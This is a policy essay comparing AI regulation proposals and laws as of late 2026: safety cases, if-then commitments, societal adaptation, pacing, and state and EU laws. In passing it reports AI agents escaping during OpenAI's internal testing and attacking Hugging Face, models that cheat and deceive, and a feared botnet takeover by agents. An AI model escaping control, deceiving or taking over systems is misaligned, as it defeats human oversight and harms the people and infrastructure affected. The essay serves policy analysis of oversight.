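SB 1047 was less strict than its reputation suggested. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and not release it if it carried an unreasonable risk of a disaster, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage. But they would not have needed official approval to release a model. If the state disagreed with a company about what was reasonable, the state would have had to prove its case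 in court. Late in the process, legislators had also lowered the standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care".

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out the most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Amodei, who wrote two public letters on the bill, also had mixed feelings about it because he had doubts about fixed lists of requirements.

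Signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, go much further by calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. They want the ban to last until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence will be safe and controllable. They don't say who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus. By requiring public support, they are also asking for consent, which is separate from proof of safety because people might reasonably reject a safe technology that would take away their jobs.

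In June 2026, Amodei proposed AI rules based on those for air safety. Large AI models would have to undergo outside testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. He wants the government to be able to block releases only for risks in these areas, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

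It is harder to tell what would happen if a test gave an unclear result. He writes that officials should block or reverse the release of models that don't meet high standards, much as an aircraft can't carry passengers until it has passed its tests. This suggests that a doubtful model would not be released. But he also describes the government acting if it determines that a model presents unacceptable risks, which suggests that a doubtful model could be. Legislators would have to choose between these rules, and in practice their choice could matter more than the list of tests.

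In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any company continues a major reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI conceded that it can't yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said publicly that the company writes safety cases before runs it expects to improve a model substantially, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. OpenAI apparently does write these documents, but by its own account they fall short of full safety cases.

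Bu Shuqing describes the review in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Another employee writes a dissent, looking for weaknesses in the safety case and separately estimating the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can stop the run. If someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause every run that relies on that argument.

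The dissent is a sensible defence against the kind of wishful thinking that ruined the Nimrod safety case. But the dissenter and all three reviewers work for the company, which loses money when a run stops. The guidelines give auditors and an internal oversight committee access to the documents, and managers who lead a run are directly responsible for its safety case, but none of this gives an outsider the power to refuse permission.

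The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, praised the guidelines but doubted that following them all would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries that any approach that relies on listing risks may miss the one that matters, a concern that people who defend waiting often raise too. He also wants companies to treat a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even when a barrier stops it. If OpenAI counted only the attempts that succeeded, a model that tried often and failed would look as safe as one that never tried.

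The last two proposals also differ in timing. A government test before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which came during internal testing. OpenAI's training rules might have caught it, but according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they cover only reinforcement learning and not the use of finished models, inside or outside the company. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before it reaches the public. A company that has to argue at each stage that its model is safe has more chances to notice a mistake in its previous argument.

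### Would the demand amount to a ban?

Critics say that requiring proof of safety amounts to a ban, because nobody knows how to prove that a general-purpose model is safe. To show that a risk is no higher than 1 in 100,000, a developer would need 300,000 representative trials without a failure, and for a novel risk nobody can say which trials are representative. A regulator who strictly enforced that limit would have to refuse every model.

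Supporters can reply that a regulator doesn't have to demand literal proof of safety. Companies have to show that new drugs are safe, and new drugs still reach patients, because regulators accept good evidence and some remaining risk. A developer could also increase capability in smaller steps. If a new model is only slightly more capable than one that people have used for a year, the old model's record is much more relevant than it would be after a large jump.

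OpenAI's experience in 2026 looks more like a delay than a ban. Its largest training run resumed within weeks. After it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, the company hoped to use the same underlying model for further training, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. But Help Net Security reports that safety monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covered, and that a significant number of research jobs stayed paused while staff moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI also chose its own standard, so its experience can't show how a stricter one would work.

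Some demands would be close to a ban. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved its guardrails. His lawyers argued that OpenAI itself admits it doesn't fully know how its product works. No large language model would pass that standard, because nobody fully knows how any of them works. The signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence openly want a ban that might last a long time, so a critic has to argue that the ban would be a mistake, not just point out that they want one.

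For less extreme systems, a government could avoid most of the problem by treating the three rules separately. It could require evidence from the developer of every large model, much as REACH does for chemicals, but apply the strict rule for doubtful results only to irreversible steps. A company that runs a model on its own servers could then go ahead on moderately good evidence and withdraw the model if something went wrong. It would need a much stronger argument to publish the weights of a model that might help people build biological weapons.

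### Rivals who don't take part

A rule can't reduce the risk from people who don't follow it. Suppose five developers are equally risky, and one of them pauses for half a year to gather evidence. If the others carry on as before, the total risk for that year falls by a tenth at most. If customers leave the paused developer for its rivals, and the rivals use the money to move faster, the total risk could rise.

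OpenAI accepts much of this. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), it complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards, and claims that its pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI now argues that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards, under shared standards, before passing each new capability threshold.

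A shared threshold requires a shared measure of capability. OpenAI suggests *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). It published its own progress on this measure even though rivals might benefit from seeing it. Two models with the same perplexity can have very different abilities after further training, which is presumably why OpenAI wants to use other tests as well. At the first threshold, it would ask developers mainly to show that people can still monitor what their models are doing.

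The most direct reply to the objection is to make the rule compulsory. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes that the company wants Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements based on capability. A national law would still not bind foreign developers. Amodei hopes to reach some of them through a coalition of democracies that would have compatible rules, share advanced chips with each other and deny those chips to adversaries.

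Controlling chips might slow a government that refuses to join, but it would do nothing about models that people have already copied. But very few organisations can train the most capable models at any given time, so a rule binding only those few would cover most new dangers when they first appeared. The objection is a good reason not to rely on one company's promise, but a weaker reason to reject a law that covers all the leading developers.

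### Who can afford the proof?

If regulators demand expensive evidence, large companies will find it easier to provide than small ones. A $20 million testing programme is 2% of a $1 billion budget, but it would use up the entire budget of a small company with $20 million. This is a fair reason to be suspicious when Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest developers, ask for strict rules. They may sincerely fear the dangers and also expect to gain from having fewer competitors.

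The usual answer is to exempt small developers. SB 1047 did this with its $100 million limit, and Amodei would require testing only for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. But Newsom's objection applies here too, because as training gets cheaper, a model below the limit may be able to do what only the largest companies' models could do a few years earlier. A government therefore can't spare every small developer the cost of testing and also ensure that every dangerous model gets tested.

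A government can make safety evidence cheaper to produce. Under REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, companies that register the same chemical have to share certain test data, so they don't each pay to repeat the same animal experiments. A small AI company that adapts a tested model could likewise reuse the original developer's safety case and supply new evidence only for its changes. The government could also run some of the tests itself and charge according to a company's size.

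### Precaution against every risk

Sunstein made the best-known objection to the strong precautionary principle, most fully in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. He argues that if the principle is applied to every risk, it forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk.

If a developer releases a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, criminals may use it to attack banks, but if the developer withholds it, banks may never find flaws that criminals later discover by other means. Nobody can prove that either choice is safe, so a regulator who took the strong principle literally would have to forbid both. Sunstein thinks that people usually avoid this deadlock without noticing it, because they look only at the risk that frightens them.

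This problem is serious for the strong principle as a general guide to life, but less serious for a rule about who must supply evidence for a particular kind of decision. Criminal courts put the burden of proof on the prosecution even though freeing a guilty person can be dangerous, and they still reach verdicts. Legislators can likewise put the burden on AI developers after comparing the likely mistakes in each direction. Sunstein himself accepts special precautions against catastrophes, provided that people also consider the precautions' downsides.

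A regulator can apply the earlier formula to the delay. Suppose a new model would help doctors save 1,000 lives a month, and its worst plausible accident would kill 10 million people. A three-month delay for testing would mean 3,000 fewer lives saved. The delay is worthwhile only if the regulator expects the tests to cut the chance of the accident by more than 0.03 percentage points, for example from 0.1% to 0.06%.

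The developer is best placed to estimate how dangerous its model is, but the regulator chose the tests, so the regulator should have to explain how much they would reduce that danger and why. If it can't, it is letting patients die to gather evidence that may not make anyone safer.

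## Which rules can work without waiting for harm or predicting it?

Regulators can't say how much a test will reduce a danger if nobody understands the danger yet, but they can adopt rules that depend less on that knowledge. One way to compare these rules is by which part of the delay each one shortens (detection, decision or implementation) and what its designers must know in advance. For example, someone who installs a smoke alarm doesn't need to know what will catch fire. But the alarm only shortens detection, so the household still needs an extinguisher and somebody willing to use it.

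### Rules about how developers work

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Stephen Casper and his co-authors, distinguishes two kinds of regulation. *Substantive regulation* limits what developers can do with their AI systems, while *process regulation* limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation.

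Casper and his co-authors think limited understanding is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing evidence. They accept that it can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, such as a ban on a food ingredient. Officials need good evidence that the ingredient harms people before they ban it, because if they are wrong they take a harmless food off the shelves. But they can require a label, which is a process rule, without knowing which ingredient is dangerous, and if people later fall ill, the label may help investigators find the cause.

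They list 15 objectives for such rules, none of which depends on naming a danger. Four of them would require developers to:

- register their most capable systems with the government, including those they don't plan to release;
- report regularly on how people use a system after its release, and with what effects;
- report substantial incidents promptly;
- document whether they have a procedure for shutting a system down.

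Registration and the two kinds of report mainly speed up detection, especially for people outside the company. Including unreleased systems matters because OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The shutdown document could speed up implementation if writing it makes a company realise it has no shutdown procedure.

But filing a report doesn't protect anyone by itself. None of the three annual risk reports X filed under the EU's Digital Services Act listed Grok as a risk. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write requirements for a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept another as its real policy.

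Casper and his co-authors reply that documents change behaviour when outsiders can examine them. They want the authorities to see everything, the public to see a redacted version, and courts to be able to compare a company's documents with those of its rivals. If a chatbot helped someone poison a reservoir, and every other developer had tested for that, its developer would struggle to explain why it hadn't. As of February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed gave courts the power to make such comparisons.

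They also point out that without a duty to document dangers, companies have a reason not to write them down. They quote legal advice warning businesses that if an engineer emails a supervisor about a possible design flaw, opposing lawyers may later use the email in court. A legal duty would make silence riskier, but fear of having their reports used in court might lead companies to keep them as vague as possible.

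Some developers worry that these reports would lead to stricter rules. Casper and his co-authors answer that this would happen only if policymakers found the information convincing enough to act on, which is the point of collecting it. The answer is reasonable, but policymakers still have to decide what to do with the evidence. In June 2026, Amodei described transparency laws as a way to keep options open and prepare to react quickly later, and he said they were not enough.

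### Promises made before the evidence arrives

An if-then commitment can shorten decision time because people agree on the response before they need it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, worked through an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. It has four steps:

1. The developer names a dangerous ability, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. In his example, the model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon.
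2. The developer states what must be in place for any model with that ability. Even a determined user must reliably fail to get the advice, and terrorists must be highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights.
3. The developer tests each model for signs that it is approaching the tripwire.
4. If the signs appear and the safeguards aren't ready, the developer doesn't release the model, or even store it, until they are.

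The third step is difficult because the most informative test would be to give novices a laboratory and a model, and see whether they could build a weapon. Researchers can make this safer by having people do similar work with a harmless germ, but that is still slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model, to learn where novices get stuck and what advice helps them. The cheapest tests involve asking a model questions about biology. If it does badly on a task much easier than building a weapon, it probably can't guide anyone through the whole process.

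Karnofsky recommends a buffer, with the developer acting when a dangerous ability seems near instead of waiting until it is clearly present. Suppose a company tests its models every three months and needs six months to build its filters. The first warning sign might appear just after a test, so the company would find it three months later and finish the filters six months after that. The sign therefore has to appear at least nine months before the dangerous ability does. If it appears later, the company has to hold the model back to keep its promise.

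People can agree to this commitment even if they disagree about when, or whether, AI will gain the ability it covers. Someone who expects the ability next year can expect strong safeguards next year, while someone who thinks it will never arrive can expect the company to pay for little beyond tests. The commitment also lets a company plan its hiring and security work around a known goal. Anthropic's early protections for Claude Opus 4 show that such a commitment can work in practice.

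An if-then commitment is weak against a danger nobody has thought of, because the developer has to name the right ability in advance. If the commitment is voluntary, the company that made it can also change it.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the best-known set of if-then commitments, and dropped a pledge to pause training if its safeguards weren't adequate. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

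Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might become less safe. It also said that tests often didn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a company couldn't meet the strictest security requirements alone. In place of the pledge, it promised to publish safety plans and regular risk reports.

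The argument about rivals is serious, because a pause by one developer reduces the total risk only a little. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the pledge in 2023. Outsiders who had counted on a pause learned that the promise would last only as long as the company thought it wise. The new reports may still help people detect a danger, but they leave more of the decision until after the evidence arrives.

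Karnofsky's primer allowed for the possibility that regulators would enforce if-then commitments. That would address both complaints, because a company couldn't rewrite the rule when it became expensive, and its domestic rivals would have to follow it too.

### Preparing everyone else

A developer's safeguards are less useful once many other people can build a similar model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how quickly this can happen. In 2020, the computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. If costs kept falling at that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million after four years, and plenty of people who wanted no safeguards could afford it.

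Models also leak. Meta let researchers request access to its Llama model in 2023, and within a week someone had put it online.

Bernardi and colleagues therefore want society to adapt, by which they mean reducing the harm from an AI ability without changing who has it. They describe harm as happening in five steps: someone develops the ability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use succeeds, and the success leads to wider damage. Controls on AI models affect the first two steps, while adaptation affects the rest in three ways.

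For example, suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping that someone will reveal a password. The company can make the attempt harder by keeping staff contact details private, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. It can train staff to spot such emails and limit who can open secret files (defence). It can also put false designs among the real ones, so that a thief who gets in can't tell which to trust (remedy).

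None of these measures depends on which model the criminal used or whether its developer cooperated. They also don't restrict honest users. A filter that blocks questions about viruses can hinder a medical student, whereas better hospital ventilation can reduce infections without stopping anyone from learning.

Adaptation mainly makes implementation faster, if people start early. Societies have often adapted late. In Britain, for example, collisions with pedestrians rose before speed limits and road safety campaigns helped bring them down.

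There is usually some time to prepare between the first AI model with a new ability and the first model with that ability that anyone can get. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers, many of whom publish their models' weights, are six to seven months behind American ones. Anthropic tried to use such a gap when it limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview.

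Six months may be enough for a large technology company to fix its products, but it is probably too short for a hospital with old equipment and one person to look after its computers. The hospital would also have to pay for defences against something an AI company had built, so a government that relies on adaptation may need to cover some of the cost.

Adaptation also requires some foresight. Bernardi and colleagues advise people to begin with a specific use, harm or impact and work out the rest of the causal chain from there. People can do this without knowing which AI system will cause the harm, but they need to have thought of the harm. Some harms also have poor remedies. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that in an extreme case a country can rerun a manipulated election, but it can't bring back people who died in an epidemic. They present adaptation as a complement to controls on models,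 and the case for it is strongest in that role.

### Slowing the danger down

Developers can also shorten the delay by postponing the dangerous ability itself. Suppose the ability will arrive in six months and a safeguard against it will take ten, leaving a delay of four months. If developers slow down so that the ability arrives in eight months, the delay falls to two, as long as they don't slow their work on the safeguard too.

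Amodei (2026) proposed this in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for two reasons. First, AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*, and he feared it could become too fast for people to understand or control. Second, the attack on Hugging Face made him worry that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This forecast is his own judgement, and nobody can test it yet.

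Amodei also explained why he had not supported earlier calls for a pause. He thought the models of 2023 were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about how a dangerous model would behave, and so would have had little use for the extra time. Current models cheat and deceive often enough for researchers to study the behavior. He believes an extra year or two of studying it could greatly reduce the risk.

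Some outside evidence suggests that progress has sped up. In November, METR concluded that AI development at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. If so, a buffer that used to give a company nine months' warning would now give it about four and a half. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that METR measured this by scores on well-specified tests, and that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report. The company said the details could have helped its competitors.

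The essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for a law. Developers would have to assess a model's risks, submit to outside tests and audits, let independent evaluators work inside the company, wait before using a powerful new model to build the next one, and meet safety standards that rise with a model's abilities. According to a Japanese report on the essay, Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), officials could stop a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from releasing it. These powers would cover the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped.

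#### Evaluators inside the company

*Embedded evaluators* are outsiders who have much the same access as employees. They can help detect problems sooner, even without knowing what to look for. For example, an evaluator at OpenAI who happened to hear about the agents' message board might have told the company's leaders about it weeks before the leaders understood the problem.

Anthropic has started on this. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company to write the November report, and Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff members ongoing access. Amodei wants evaluators to be free to publish what they find, with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*

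For now, the company decides what the evaluators can see. Mowshowitz thinks the access falls short of what Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that those supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators can't force a company to act, though those who can publish a warning may shame it into acting.

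#### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei proposes that after a large jump in ability, a developer should wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve its successors. People could use that time to study the model. Legislators could write this rule without naming the danger, but they would have to define what counts as a large jump.

Anthropic is trying a much shorter wait of 14 days. During that time it may still use the model for safety and security research, once it has checked that the model is safe to use internally. Amodei said the wait could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

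In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 12 weeks, and six waits of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would add at most about 12 to 18 months. The actual delay could be shorter, because the company could keep using its previous model for the same research while it waited.

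Fourteen days is also short compared with how long companies have taken to deal with problems. The delay in the Hugging Face case was 55 days, which even a 60-day wait would barely have covered.

#### Starting the next model later

Anthropic also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Mynavi News reports that the company moved the start from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. It moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic says it will wait longer if the improvements aren't good enough in January.

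This is a real concession from a company that nine months earlier had dropped its pledge to pause, but it is still voluntary. The company chose how long to delay and will itself decide whether the improvements are good enough.

#### Too little, or too much?

Many critics want a complete stop. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that developers need many years, not one or two, to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist.

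Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares developers to drivers heading toward a cliff. Drivers who plan to brake only near the edge need to know where it is and how well their brakes work. Westover thinks developers know neither well enough, and that auditors under pressure would approve dangerous models anyway.

Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that developers can make it safe. Others use the same worry about China to oppose any slowdown.

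ChinaTalk offers a partial answer to them. Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models by training on their answers and copying methods that have already worked. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so they would slow down somewhat too. The estimate is rough, but it makes a slowdown of several months look less dangerous than people often assume. It doesn't help much with the slowdown of many years that Lifland wants, which is why he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary.

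### What the law required in December 2026

Three American states have passed laws on the most capable AI models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, describes them as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so they are mostly process rules.

California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they assessed the risks of each new model. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and the state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation.

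A reporting deadline shortens only the time between noticing an incident and reporting it. In the Medicare case, a 15-day limit would have cut at most 25 days from the 84 that passed before OpenAI told the government. California's rule probably wouldn't have applied, because its definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. Reports of near misses would often warn officials earlier, but a developer can keep many near misses private.

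New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require independent audits of whether developers follow their own safety plans. The audits could make the paperwork more reliable, but models could improve a lot before then if they keep up their recent pace.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

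Officials can use these powers in response to a serious risk, without waiting for someone to be harmed. Having the powers in advance also saves time, and the Commission doesn't have to rely on a lucky technicality, as the FDA did in 1937. But the Commission still has to notice the danger and decide to act, and a recall can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

In early December 2026, the United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI, and Congress was debating whether such a law should override state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

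The technology industry wants one national standard. Matt Schruers, who heads an industry association, argues that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small businesses. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, who objects that the bill would hold states back for three years, which he calls "a lifetime in AI." If a new danger appeared in the first of those years and Congress didn't act, states would have to wait two more years to add a duty to report it.

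Amodei says he wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states largely free to go further. But according to Common Dreams, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic harm. Under a rule like that, officials would have to wait until they had very little time left to act.

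Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, say that it is still unclear what form any federal action will take and that states may move faster. California may be one of them. Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, reports that in November the state published recommendations, not yet binding, for new laws on safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers for the state.

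| Arrangement | Delay it shortens | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Process rules | Detection | Someone still has to read the reports and act on them |
| If-then commitments | Decision, and implementation if the developer prepares early | Dangers nobody named, and promises a company can change |
| Societal adaptation | Implementation | Harms that arrive before the defences or have no good remedy |
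| Embedded evaluators | Detection | Evaluators can't make a company stop |
| Waiting periods and slower development | None directly, but people have more time for all three | Developers who don't take part |
| EU enforcement powers | Implementation | Slow detection or decisions, and copies of a model that people already have |
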